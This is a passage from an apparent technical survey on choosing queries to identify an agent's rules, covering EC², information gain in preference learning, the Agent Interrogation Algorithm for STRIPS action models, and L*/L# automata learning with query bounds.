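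Eleven queries are enough to identify the fault, one for the convention and one for each of the ten lamps. However, asking about the convention alone gives no information about the fault, and neither does asking about the first lamp without knowing the convention, so each of these queries has an expected gain of zero. Testing for a single fault has a tiny positive gain, so the greedy rule tests the faults one by one, which takes about 512 queries on average. The lamps become useful only once the user knows more, which adaptive submodularity rules out. Choosing queries by how much they improve the user's final decision fails in the same way. Measuring information about the whole model, including the convention, would have worked here, because the queries about the convention and each lamp would then have a gain of one bit each.

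Golovin and colleagues propose a rule that handles both cases, called EC² (for "equivalence class edge cutting"):

1. Group the candidate models by the conclusion that the user would draw from them.
2. Link every two models that belong to different groups, and give the link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. Cut a link when a response rules out at least one of its two models.
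4. Choose the query with the highest expected weight of cut links per unit of cost, and stop when no links remain.

In the chilled-food example, 99 links connect the dangerous model to the others. Checking for that model cuts all 99 whatever the response, while any other query cuts 1.98 on average. In the lamp example, a query about the convention or any one lamp cuts three quarters of the links, while a test for a single fault cuts about 0.3% on average. EC² therefore picks the right queries in both examples.

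Golovin and colleagues derived a guarantee that EC² asks, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best policy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any model. Their derivation relied on the theorem with the faulty proof, so that factor is no longer proven. But the expected weight of cut links is adaptive submodular, so the 2022 theorem still gives a logarithmic factor with a larger constant.

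Grouping also helps when responses contain errors. Suppose the questioner knows that exactly one response to a set of yes/no queries would be wrong, but not which one. They can replace each candidate model with several copies, each with a different response reversed, and put all copies of a model in one group. If any two original models differ on at least three queries, finding the right group identifies the model, even if the questioner never finds out which response was wrong.

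### Identifying how people weigh risks

Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation of EC² with 11 volunteers as the agents. The candidate models were four economic theories of how people value a lottery. In each query, the volunteer chose between two lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars at different probabilities.

| Theory | What determines a lottery's value | Volunteers it described best |
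|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the average payoff | 7 |
| Prospect theory | gains and losses, with losses weighing more and probabilities distorted | 2 |
| Mean-variance-skewness | the average, spread and lopsidedness of the payoffs | 1 |
| Constant relative risk aversion | payoffs adjusted for a fixed degree of risk aversion | 1 |

Before any people were questioned, six methods of choosing queries were tested on 1,000 simulated volunteers, each of whom followed a known theory but chose partly at random. The approximation of EC² identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain did, and information gain did better than random queries. Generalised binary search, value of information and uncertainty sampling, which picks the query with the least predictable response, all did significantly worse than random queries.

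The advantage over information gain disappeared in a harder test. The first simulation used fixed parameters for each theory, such as how much more a loss weighs than a gain. When Golovin and colleagues let the parameters vary across 500 simulated volunteers, information gain did marginally better. They suggest that the wider range may have made some theories hard to tell apart. It also violated assumptions behind their approximation.

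The human volunteers answered 30 queries each, and the researchers paid out one of the chosen lotteries at random so that the choices mattered. Four equally likely theories have an entropy of only 2 bits, so two error-free responses could in principle be enough to identify the right one. But people don't choose consistently, and each theory's predictions also depend on its parameters. This part of the experiment shows that a program can choose such queries while the person is answering, but it can't show how often the method was right, because no one knows the volunteers' true rules. Golovin and colleagues note that conclusions about the theories themselves would need a larger sample.

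### Disagreement and uncertainty

Another option is to ask the query on which the candidates disagree most. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, use this to find which of several language models does best on a user's task when each reference answer is expensive. If P(j) is the probability that model j is the best one, and s(j, k) measures how similar the responses of models j and k are, their rule picks the query with the lowest value of

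Σ P(j) P(k) s(j, k)

where the sum runs over all pairs of models. They derive this from information gain with several approximations, because calculating the gain exactly would require a sum over every possible reference answer. If similarity is 1 for identical responses and 0 for all others, the formula becomes Σ P(r)², and the rule is the same as generalised binary search. The advantage of a graded measure is that two paraphrases of the same answer count as near agreement.

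Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the rule on 23 datasets and 156 language models. On every dataset, it needed fewer reference answers than the best of five competing methods, by up to 81.8%. The competitors included two simpler measures of disagreement. The task differs from identifying a single agent's rules because the questioner can see all the candidates' responses before obtaining a reference answer, but an assessor who can simulate each candidate model can also work out the responses in advance.

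Uncertainty sampling considers only how hard the response is to predict. One can see what it leaves out by writing the expected information gain in an equivalent form:

EIG(Q) = (entropy of the response) − (average entropy of the response if the model were known)

Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term. For a deterministic agent, the second term is zero, so the two rules select the same queries. For an agent that acts partly at random, uncertainty sampling may select queries whose responses are unpredictable under every model. In an extreme case, the query asks a robot to toss a fair coin. The response has 1 bit of entropy but gives no information about the robot's rules. This helps explain why uncertainty sampling did worse than random queries on the simulated volunteers.

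### Preference questions and volume removal

The same problem can affect questions about a person's goals. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that learns what its user wants by showing two or more possible movements and asking which one the user prefers. The user is the agent, and the robot is trying to learn the user's reward function, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. The robot assumes that the user usually picks the option with the higher reward but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the options have similar rewards.

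Many earlier systems chose such questions by volume removal, which aims to remove as much of the space of reward functions as possible. Suppose the user's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, because an error-free answer would cut the range in half, but hardly anyone can tell these speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues show that even a question with identical options gets the highest possible score. The score is again 1 − Σ P(r)², but P(r) now includes the randomness in the user's choices. With two options, the score is highest when each has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the reason. The table compares such a question with two others that the user can answer with certainty.

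| Question | Predicted choices | Volume removal score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 50–50 under every reward function | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Clearly different movements, even split | half of the reward functions imply one choice, half the other | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Clearly different movements, uneven split | 60% imply one choice, 40% the other | 0.48 | 0.97 bits |

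Volume removal therefore ranks the useless question above the useful one in the bottom row. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on other, more informative ones. Information gain fixes this by subtracting the user's uncertainty from the entropy of the response. When the two movements are identical, the response has an entropy of 1 bit, and it would still have 1 bit if the robot knew the reward function, so the gain is zero. As a result, the rule favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give confidently.

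In four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, information gain learned the reward function faster than volume removal. This remained true when users could answer "about equal", an option that stops questions comparing identical movements from getting the top score. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on people, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

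The correction depends on knowing how the user makes choices. If the robot underestimates how often people confuse similar speeds, it will overestimate what it can learn from asking people to compare them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future robots could learn a separate model of each user's choices.

### More plans than a program can score

Finding the query with the highest score requires comparing all the available queries, and most planning agents allow far too many. In Logistics, even ignoring which objects each action applies to, there are 2^18 × 6^10, or about 1.6 × 10^13, queries that combine a conceivable starting state with a ten-step plan. A program that scored a million of them every second would take six months to choose one. Computing each score exactly would also require a sum over all 7^108 candidate models.

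Sampling can reduce both the number of questions to score and the number of models used to score them. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random questions, estimated each one's score from a sample of reward functions, and picked the best. Chan and Cotterell choose their queries from a finite sample of inputs and estimate the gain with programs that a language model proposes. Sampling queries works well when good ones are common, as they are when almost any two different movements reveal something about a user's preferences. Random plans are less promising because many fail at the first step when its preconditions don't hold. If only one query in a million separates the remaining models, a random sample of 500,000 has a 61% chance of containing none.

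Adaptive submodularity also reduces how many queries the program has to rescore. A query's expected benefit can't rise as responses come in, so its old score is an upper limit on its current one. The program can therefore skip any query whose old score is below the best new score it has found. Golovin and Krause report that this made the greedy rule roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two problems of choosing where to take sensor readings. But the program must still score every query once at the start, which is impractical when the list is too long. Verma and colleagues avoid the list by having a planner construct a query on which two candidate models differ.

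## Hierarchical questioning, from abstract models to detailed ones

A planner can construct a query that separates two models, but the Logistics domain has about 10^91 candidate models, far too many to compare in pairs. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm of Verma and colleagues compares incomplete models instead. It starts with a model that contains no rules, adds one detail at a time, and tests each detail on the agent. When the algorithm rejects a detail, it also rejects every complete model that contains that detail.

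### One slot at a time

A STRIPS model has two slots for each pair of an action and a fact, one for the fact in the action's preconditions and one for the fact in its effects. A model with *F* facts and *A* actions therefore has 2 × F × A slots, each with three possible values.

| Value | In the preconditions | In the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | the fact must be true | the fact becomes true |
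| Negative | the fact must be false | the fact becomes false |
| Absent | the fact makes no difference | the fact stays as it was |

An abstract model fills some slots and leaves the others open, so it stands for every complete model that agrees with it on the filled ones. The empty model leaves all slots open and stands for all the candidates. The algorithm starts there and repeats these steps until no slot is open:

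1. Choose an open slot.
2. Make three variants of the current abstract model, one for each value of the slot.
3. Take two of the variants and find a query to which they predict different responses.
4. Put the query to the agent, and discard a variant if its prediction conflicts with the response.
5. Do the same for the other pairs, then go on to the next slot with the variants that survive.

Usually one variant survives. If no query separates two of them, the algorithm keeps both.

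Suppose the action load_truck involves three facts: the truck is at the location, the package is at the location, and the package is in the truck. The action has six slots, each with three variants, which gives 3^6 = 729 complete models, including redundant ones. Rejecting an abstract model removes all its completions, which number three if one slot is open, 3 × 3 = 9 if two are open, and 27 if three are open. Early rejections therefore remove the most models. Each variant of the first slot leaves five slots open and stands for 3^5 = 243 complete models, so rejecting two of the three variants removes 486 of the 729. If one variant survives at each slot, the program considers only 6 × 3 = 18 abstract models.

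Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice, a diagram with the empty model at the top and the complete models at the bottom. Each node is a set of filled slots, and each line downward fills one more. Six slots give 2^6 = 64 nodes, and the 216 slots in Logistics give 2^216. The program builds only the nodes along a single path down.

### Building a query with a planner

To find a query for two variants, the program has a planner simulate both at once. It keeps two copies of every fact, one for each variant, and gives both copies the same starting state. An action is available if at least one variant allows it. If both allow it, each variant's effects change its own copy of the facts. If only one allows it, a flag goes up. The planner's goal is a state in which

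the flag is up, or some fact is true in one copy and false in the other

A plan that reaches this goal, together with the starting state, is a distinguishing query. For example, suppose one variant requires both the truck and the package to be at the location, while the other requires only the truck. If only the truck is there at the start, the plan "load the package" raises the flag immediately. If the variants disagree about an effect, such as whether the package leaves its original location, the planner starts with both in place, and the two copies differ after one step.

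The variants differ in a single slot, so the plan always ends with the action that slot belongs to. Any earlier steps only set up the situation. No plan in the experiments had more than three steps.

An open slot can make a query misleading. *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021) gives an example with a robot that handles toy blocks. One draft correctly requires a block to be on the table before the robot can pick it up, and the other wrongly requires it to be off the table. Neither draft covers putting a block down yet, so in both drafts that action changes nothing. The query starts with the block off the table and has the robot put it down and pick it up again. The robot completes both steps, as the wrong draft predicts. The correct draft predicts that the robot will fail to pick the block up, so the program would discard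 it.

To prevent this, the program adds a placeholder fact, meaning "unknown", to the preconditions of actions that the drafts don't yet describe. The placeholder is false in the starting state, so neither draft allows the robot to put the block down, and the planner has to look for a plan without that step. The program begins with preconditions because the placeholder blocks every action in an empty model, and filling an effect slot doesn't unblock any of them.

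### A failed query and its repair

The program collects starting states by letting the agent wander around the simulator. Suppose it first tests whether the truck must be at the location before loading. From a state with both truck and package in place, the agent loads successfully, which rules out the negative value. To separate positive from absent, the program then tries a state with the package in place but the truck elsewhere. Only the positive variant predicts failure in this state, and the agent does fail, so the program keeps that variant.

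The algorithm still can't discard the absent variant, because a precondition in an open slot may have caused the failure. It therefore never discards anything when the agent fails to complete a plan. Instead, it runs a repair step that searches its stored states for one that contains all the facts of the failed state and in which the action works. The state with both truck and package in place meets both conditions. The package was not in the truck in that state, so being in the truck can't be a requirement for loading.

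In Marpally's description, the program then removes facts from the working state one at a time. Loading fails if either the truck or the package is missing, so both facts are positive preconditions. A single repair has filled two slots and ruled out one value of a third.

The program must still determine whether the package has to be outside the truck. To test this, it needs a state in which the package is both in the truck and at the location. An agent that only applies its rules to a list of facts will accept this state and load the package, which shows that the slot should be marked absent. A realistic simulator would reject the state, so the program would keep both the negative and the absent variant. This wouldn't affect prediction, because both variants give the same result in every state that can occur.

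The program needs no further queries to determine the effects. When the agent loaded the package in the first query, the final state had the package in the truck and no longer at the location, and the truck had not moved. This fills all three effect slots once the program sets redundant values aside. The program also stores the agent's responses and reuses them when it needs the same query again.

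In this run, four different queries identify one model out of 343, not counting redundant models. Four yes/no answers could distinguish at most 16 models. These queries can distinguish more because the final state provides the answers to several questions at once.

### What the proofs assume

Verma and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm stops with models functionally equivalent to the agent's own. This guarantee depends on three steps, each of which needs its own assumptions.

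The planner must find a distinguishing query whenever one exists, and Verma and colleagues prove that it does for a given starting state. The program tries the states in its stock until one yields a plan, so the stock has to contain a suitable state. In the experiments, the stock held at most 60 states per domain. If every crate in those states is blue, the planner can't produce a query about red crates, and the program will treat two models as equivalent even though a user could tell them apart.

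The program must also never discard a correct variant. The proof is by induction on the number of filled slots, starting with the empty model, which contains no errors. If the current abstract model also contains no errors, its variants and the agent reach the last step of the plan in matching states, because the placeholder keeps undescribed actions out of the plan. If the agent then completes the plan, a variant that predicted failure has a wrong precondition, and a variant that predicted a fact the agent doesn't report has a wrong effect. This argument holds only if the agent never changes, its actions don't involve chance, and it reports the final state completely and truthfully. Verma, Karia and Srivastava later built QACE, a program for actions with random outcomes.

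The process must end because there are finitely many slots and every round fills at least one, either by discarding variants or through a repair. A repair needs a state in which the failed action works. If the agent never reached one while wandering, the program has no state to remove facts from. The agent's true model must also be among the candidates, so its rules have to fit the user's vocabulary and the STRIPS form.

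### Results in planning domains

Verma and colleagues gave agents hidden models from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and ran the algorithm on ten problems in each of ten domains. They also tested it on two agents that report states as pictures. The algorithm learned the correct models.

| Domain | Facts | Actions | Slots (2 × F × A) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
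| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (pictures) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (pictures) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

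The average time per query was 5 to 24 milliseconds in nine of the competition domains. In Freecell, a card game, it was 2.24 seconds, so finding queries can become slow.

In Logistics, 68 queries were enough, although the counting bound for yes/no questions is 304. Each response includes the final state, so it can supply more than one bit. The average was about 4.5 bits per response in Logistics and, by the same calculation, about 11 in Barman.

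These averages look better than they should, however, because 2 × F × A includes slots that cannot apply. In Blocksworld, a robot hand stacks blocks, and the nine facts describe up to two blocks. Picking a block up from the table involves only one block, so five of the nine facts, such as whether one block is on the other, cannot apply to that action. Two of the four actions involve one block and two involve two, which leaves 2 × (4 + 4 + 9 + 9) = 52 slots instead of 72. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, by Srivastava and Verma, also lists 52 for Blocksworld and gives similarly reduced figures for five other domains.

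If the versions of the domains are the same, the original experiments took 17 queries for 20 slots in Gripper, 48 for 52 in Blocksworld, 370 for 402 in Rovers, 134 for 134 in Termes and 39 for 36 in Miconic. The algorithm asks roughly one query per applicable slot. In Gripper, Blocksworld and Rovers, each response then gives about 1.5 or 1.6 bits, close to the log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits needed to choose among three values. This is still a very good result, because the number of candidate models grows exponentially with the number of slots, while the number of queries grows roughly linearly. Srivastava and Verma report slightly lower counts, such as 316 in Rovers, from a later experiment in which the algorithm had to match the accuracy of DAAISy, a program that updates an old model.

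Verma and colleagues write that their algorithm never needed as many queries as there are slots, but Doors, the exception, took 252 queries for 40 slots. Comparing three pairs of variants for every slot would account for only 120 queries. The rest probably came from repairs and from equivalent variants that the program kept. Marpally's simulator interface also treats an impossible starting state as a plan that fails before its first step, which may have triggered extra repairs.

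### Comparison with learning from records

Verma and colleagues compared their algorithm with FAMA, a 2019 program by Aineto, Celorrio and Onaindia that learns action models from recorded runs. They gave FAMA random three-step runs, as long as the longest plans in their own queries. FAMA sometimes approached the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then kept rising and falling with more runs, so a user would not know when to stop collecting them. If a fact happened to be true in all the runs so far, FAMA could add it as a false precondition and drop it later. Verma and colleagues' algorithm settled on the correct model and took less time per query.

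FAMA also failed outright in several domains. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, set up a faulty planning problem for Logistics, and couldn't learn Termes because that domain has negative preconditions, which FAMA doesn't support.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from choosing the queries well, because the two programs differ both in the data they receive and in how they learn from it. Giving FAMA the runs that the interrogation algorithm had requested would have separated these effects.

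### Agents that respond with pictures

The agents in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing blocks, and Doors, a game about finding keys, did not represent the user's facts. They responded with an image of the final state. Marpally's program divided each image into grid cells, identified their contents by colour or by matching them to stored pictures, and translated them into facts that the algorithm could use as before. For example, an empty cell became "this cell is clear". PDDLGym, the software behind both games, comes with the true models, so the researchers could check the learned models against them.

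These tests show that an agent doesn't need to share the user's language. Marpally assumed that the translation was free of errors, so the tests don't show how the method performs when images are misread. A misread image could eliminate the true model, just as a false response could.

### Queries about preconditions, and causal claims

If an agent can name the preconditions of a failed action, two queries per action would reduce the total for Freecell from 535 to 20. Verma and Srivastava show that these queries belong to the same complexity classes as queries about a plan's outcome when the agent has all its possible moves stored in a database. But agents that use a simulator almost never have such a database, and the experiments used only queries about a plan's outcome.

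Verma and Srivastava also argue that the learned models describe causes, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defines them. Roughly, a set of one or more facts causes an outcome if the facts and the outcome both hold, changing those facts while keeping certain others fixed would change the outcome, and no smaller set would do. The truck's presence is a cause of successful loading in this sense, because loading fails if the package stays in place and the truck is elsewhere. Unlike a program that only watches the agent, the algorithm can intervene. It sets up starting states, which reveals preconditions, and tells the agent which actions to take, which reveals effects.

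The causality theorem states that the learned model contains exactly the causal relationships in the agent's true model. Its proof requires the two models to have identical entries, but the earlier theorem guarantees only functional equivalence. In the load_truck run with a realistic simulator, two models remained. One allows loading only if the package isn't already in the truck, and the other doesn't have this condition. They predict the same results in every possible state but contain different causal relationships. The causal claim therefore holds only when no such alternative remains.

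Facts that depend on each other cause a related difficulty. If the tester moves the truck away from location 1, the truck has to be somewhere else, so two facts change at once. Verma and Srivastava call this a soft intervention. The tester may not be able to tell which change made the difference.

### Discovering capabilities

The algorithm needs a list of actions, and some agents offer only keystrokes. The effect of a keystroke depends on the situation. The right arrow moves the player if the next cell is clear and does nothing if there is a wall. In their work on capabilities, Verma and colleagues have the program find more useful actions itself:

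1. The program gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through.
2. It translates each state into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats. Every remaining change from one state to the next is a candidate capability.
3. It drafts the effects of each candidate from the facts that changed, replaces particular objects with general terms such as "monster" and "cell", and merges candidates that now match.
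4. It uses the interrogation algorithm to settle the remaining slots.

For the last step, the program translates the plan into a series of waypoints, which are detailed game states, because an agent that knows only keystrokes can't carry out an instruction such as "defeat the monster". It then asks the agent to get from each waypoint to the next using any keystrokes. For example, to test whether the monster must be alive before the player can defeat it, the program starts with a living monster next to the player and sets the same scene without the monster as the target. The agent reaches the target, so the program discards the variant that requires the monster to be dead.

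Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions fit all the recorded behaviour and that the agent can do what they describe. If the supply of random tasks is unlimited and covers every capability, the program finds all the capabilities with probability 1. The proofs assume local connectivity, which means that if two detailed states look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from either one to the other. In the Zelda-like game, the vocabulary leaves out which way the player is facing, but the condition still holds because the player can turn around. It would fail if the vocabulary left out whether a bridge had collapsed, because the agent could not rebuild the bridge.

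The researchers tested the method on four games, using agents that searched for a route to each waypoint and agents that followed a fixed, hand-written policy. Both types needed more queries on larger game grids. The policy agents answered each query faster but almost always needed more queries, because many waypoints did not lie on the routes their policies took. This illustrates the difference between a capability and a possible move. A searching agent can reach any waypoint the game allows, while a policy agent can fail to reach one because of how it was programmed.

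Marpally's thesis gives exact figures for an earlier version that learned separate rules for particular cells and objects.

| Game | Grid cells | Actions found | Slots | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 12 | 6 | 288 | 235 |
| Zelda | 64 | 16 | 2,688 | 2,423 |
| Escape | 42 | 31 | 4,464 | 3,602 |
| Snowman | 64 | 51 | 9,996 | 8,401 |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | 64 | 58 | 14,732 | 11,115 |

Marpally compares these numbers with a naive method that tests every slot in every conceivable state, which would take about 10^20 queries even for the smallest Zelda grid. A fairer baseline is one query per slot, and the algorithm used only 10% to 25% fewer queries than that. Larger grids need more queries because this version has to relearn essentially the same move for each cell. The later version avoids much of this repetition by replacing particular cells with general terms.

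No true model of these games exists in the user's vocabulary, so Marpally checked whether the learned rules could reproduce the recorded runs. They could, but the program had discovered its actions from the same runs, so this is a weak test of how the rules would do in new situations.

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people for the user study that compared capabilities with keystrokes, but after quality checks they analysed answers from only 43 people who had seen capabilities and 41 who had seen keystrokes. Each person answered only five questions about how the player could get from one pictured state to another. The study did not compare the learned descriptions with a summary written by a person.

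### Vocabulary, rules with "or", and simulators

The most basic objection is that the user has to supply the facts. Srivastava and Verma point to workplaces where people already share terms, training in a fixed vocabulary, and software that learns a user's concepts. None of these guarantees that the vocabulary covers what matters to the agent. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) argues more broadly that it is unrealistic to expect a learner working from records to see complete STRIPS actions and states. The interrogation algorithm also needs this information, including which objects each action involves and the full state after every plan. This is reasonable for a robot in a simulator, but a person watching a real robot may not see what is inside a closed truck.

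Restricting preconditions to facts joined by "and" can cause errors that depend on chance. For the robot that needs either a free gripper or a free forklift, the result depends on the state from which the repair step starts. If both are free, taking away either one leaves the robot able to lift, so the program marks both as irrelevant. The learned model then predicts that a robot with neither can lift the box. If only the gripper is free, the program marks it as essential. The guarantee doesn't cover this robot, and the program has no built-in check that would warn the user.

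A simulator also has to accept the states that the program needs to test, which is difficult when facts are linked. In the Zelda-like game, "the player is next to the monster" follows from their positions. If the program removes only this fact to check whether the player still wins the fight, the resulting state contradicts itself and the simulator rejects it. The program may then take the rejection as evidence that the action needs the fact. Marpally acknowledges that the program can learn false preconditions in this way. Avoiding them would require searching all valid states for one in which the action works without the fact, which takes a lot of computation.

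### Distinguishing two variants or testing many facts at once

The algorithm accepts any query that separates two variants, whereas an information-based rule would select the query that reveals the most. The difference is small for a single slot, which has only three possible values. It can be large across slots, because most facts are irrelevant to most actions and a questioner who expects this can test many facts together.

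Suppose 100 facts could be positive preconditions of an action, three of them actually are, and the questioner has a state in which the action works. Removing the facts one at a time, as in the repair step, takes 100 queries. The questioner could instead remove all 100 at once. The action fails, so at least one fact matters, and repeated halving finds one such fact in at most seven more queries. The questioner then keeps that fact in place and repeats this with the others. Finding all three takes at most 24 queries, and one more confirms that the other 97 are irrelevant.

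This shortcut requires the questioner to be able to switch off facts freely and in any combination, which is often impossible in a realistic simulator because its facts are linked. The planner's approach has the advantage of not needing an estimate of which slots are likely to matter. Verma and colleagues note that their algorithm could also use measures of information where these are available. Such measures would fit naturally into the choice of the next slot and the repair step, while the planner would still construct the queries.

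## Guessing a whole model and asking for a counterexample

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm fills in a model one slot at a time, so the model is complete only at the end. A questioner can instead guess a complete model early, find a case in which it fails, and use that case to improve the guess. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for finite-state machines like Moore's. The questioner only needs to know which inputs the agent accepts and be able to return it to its starting state before each query, without needing a vocabulary of facts.

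*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the standard version, a game between a learner, who wants to identify a machine, and a teacher, who knows it. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and asks how the machine responds to it. The name comes from formal language theory, where the learner asks whether the sequence belongs to the set that the machine accepts. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete model and asks whether it is functionally equivalent to the machine. If it isn't, the teacher must give a counterexample, an input sequence for which the model predicts the wrong response.

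### L* on a device with one button

Angluin's algorithm is called L*. Suppose the machine has a button and a lamp. The lamp is on at the start and comes on again after every third press, but the learner doesn't know this.

L* keeps a table in which each row is a way of reaching a state, such as pressing once, and each column is a test to run from there. At first the only test is to look at the lamp. The lamp is on after no presses and off after one or two. L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state, so it has found two states. Its first guess is that one press turns the lamp off and further presses do nothing.

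The teacher rejects this guess and gives three presses as the counterexample, because the lamp is then on again. The guess treated one press and two presses as leading to the same state, but pressing again leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. The last press of the counterexample therefore distinguishes the two states, and L* adds it to the table as a new test.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
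|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |

The row for two presses now differs from the rows above it, so two presses lead to a third state. The row for three presses matches the row for none, so the third press must lead back to the start. The learner presents this three-state model, and the teacher accepts it. The process took two equivalence queries and four membership queries, for zero, one, two and four presses, because the counterexample supplied the response to three.

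*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) traces L* to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. According to this theorem, two input sequences lead to the same state of the smallest possible machine exactly when every continuation produces the same result after both. L* therefore returns the smallest machine that behaves the same as the real one.

### What a counterexample is worth

Moore's combination lock shows how one equivalence query can replace many membership queries. Suppose a lock opens for a single code of 20 binary symbols, and each attempt starts afresh. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes, so a learner who has only membership queries may need about a million attempts. With an equivalence query, the learner can guess that the lock never opens. The teacher must then give a sequence that opens the lock as a counterexample, which reveals the code.

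*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) proves that if the teacher answers wrong guesses with only "no", without a counterexample, no learner can identify every finite-state machine with a number of queries polynomial in the number of states. In the proof, the teacher does not fix the code in advance. They answer "closed" to every attempt and "no" to every guess, and each answer rules out at most one code. After a million queries, at least 48,576 codes would still fit all the answers, so the learner couldn't know which was right.

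The counterexample gives the learner 20 bits of information at once, while a failed attempt gives almost none. But someone still has to find the code, and Angluin's game counts only the learner's queries, not the teacher's work.

Membership queries are still necessary. No learner that relies on equivalence queries alone can identify every finite-state machine with polynomially many of them.

### Bounds for L* and L#

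Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct model, k the number of different inputs and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every wrong guess leads L* to at least one new state, so it makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. The original L* adds every initial part of a counterexample to its table as a row, and also a row for each input that could come next. The number of table entries, and therefore of membership queries, is at most

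(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n

which is of order kmn². This is polynomial, but long counterexamples make it expensive. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a cheaper way to use them. Somewhere along the counterexample, the guess moves to the wrong state, and a query about the midpoint shows in which half to look for the error. Repeated halving takes about log₂ m queries, or ten for a counterexample of 1,000 inputs.

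Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, present a successor called L#. L* merges states until it finds a difference between them, while L# keeps a list of states that it has already proved to be different. It tries every input in each listed state and examines the state that results:

1. If the new state differs from every state on the list, L# adds it to the list.
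2. If the new state could still be the same as either of two listed states, L# runs a test that separates those two. They respond differently, so the new state can match at most one of them, and L# rules out the other.
3. Once every new state has exactly one possible match, L# has a complete model and asks an equivalence query.

There are about kn new states, each with at most n possible matches, which accounts for kn² queries. Processing the counterexamples takes another n log m queries. The total is of order kn² + n log m, which equals the best known bound for any algorithm of this kind.

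Wissmann gives the exact limit for L#, counting both kinds of query:

(k + 1) × n × (n + 1) + (n + 1) × ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For a machine with 50 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of up to 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 28,561 queries, while the one for the original L* gives about 27 million. The 20-symbol lock has 21 states, one for each stage of entering the code and one for a failed or finished attempt. With counterexamples of up to 32 symbols, L# would need at most 1,497 queries.

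Wissmann proved the bound in Agda, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such checks are useful in this field, where the proof of Golovin and Krause's greedy guarantee was faulty. An AI model, Claude Fable, wrote some details of the L# proof, which Agda also checked. Wissmann also found that the same bound holds when the machine reports only its last output instead of its output after every input.

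### Tests in place of the teacher

In practice, the learner rarely has a teacher who knows the machine. It can easily replace membership queries by running the real system and observing what it does, but equivalence queries are harder to replace. Fica and Otop point out that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is equivalent to a given automaton, so practical applications only approximate these queries. The learner runs the system on many input sequences and compares the responses with the guess, and any mismatch serves as a counterexample.

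Conformance testing searches for a counterexample systematically. The tester brings the system to each state in the guessed model, tries every input sequence up to a certain length, and checks which state results. If the system passes every test and is known to have at most e more states than the guess, the guess is correct. However, the number of tests grows roughly as k^e, where k is the number of possible inputs. Yannakakis described this exponential growth for checking a machine against its specification.

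In the lock example, the learner's first guess, that the lock never opens, is a model with one state, but the lock has 21. To be sure of finding the mistake without a teacher, the tester has to allow for 20 extra states, which takes on the order of 2^20 tests. These are the roughly one million attempts that the teacher's counterexample had spared the learner.

Random tests are easier to run but prove less. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling. If the guess is wrong for more than a fraction ε of input sequences drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the probability that it passes N independent tests is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1%, this bound falls below 5% after 299 tests.

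A learner who makes several guesses has several chances to be fooled, so later guesses need more tests. To keep the total risk below δ, it is enough to test the i-th guess on

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

sequences, rounded up. For an error rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, this is 369 tests for the first guess and about 69 more for each one after that. The learner can then be 95% confident that the model they accept is wrong for at most 1% of sequences from the same distribution.

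This guarantee is much weaker than equivalence and may leave out what the user cares about. If the test sequences are random 20-symbol codes, the guess that the lock never opens passes 369 tests with probability above 99.9%. The guarantee still holds, because the guess is wrong for fewer than one code in a million, but anyone relying on the model would conclude that the lock has no code. Random tests could similarly miss a delivery robot's misbehavior if it occurs only after one rare series of instructions.

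### Bank cards and network protocols

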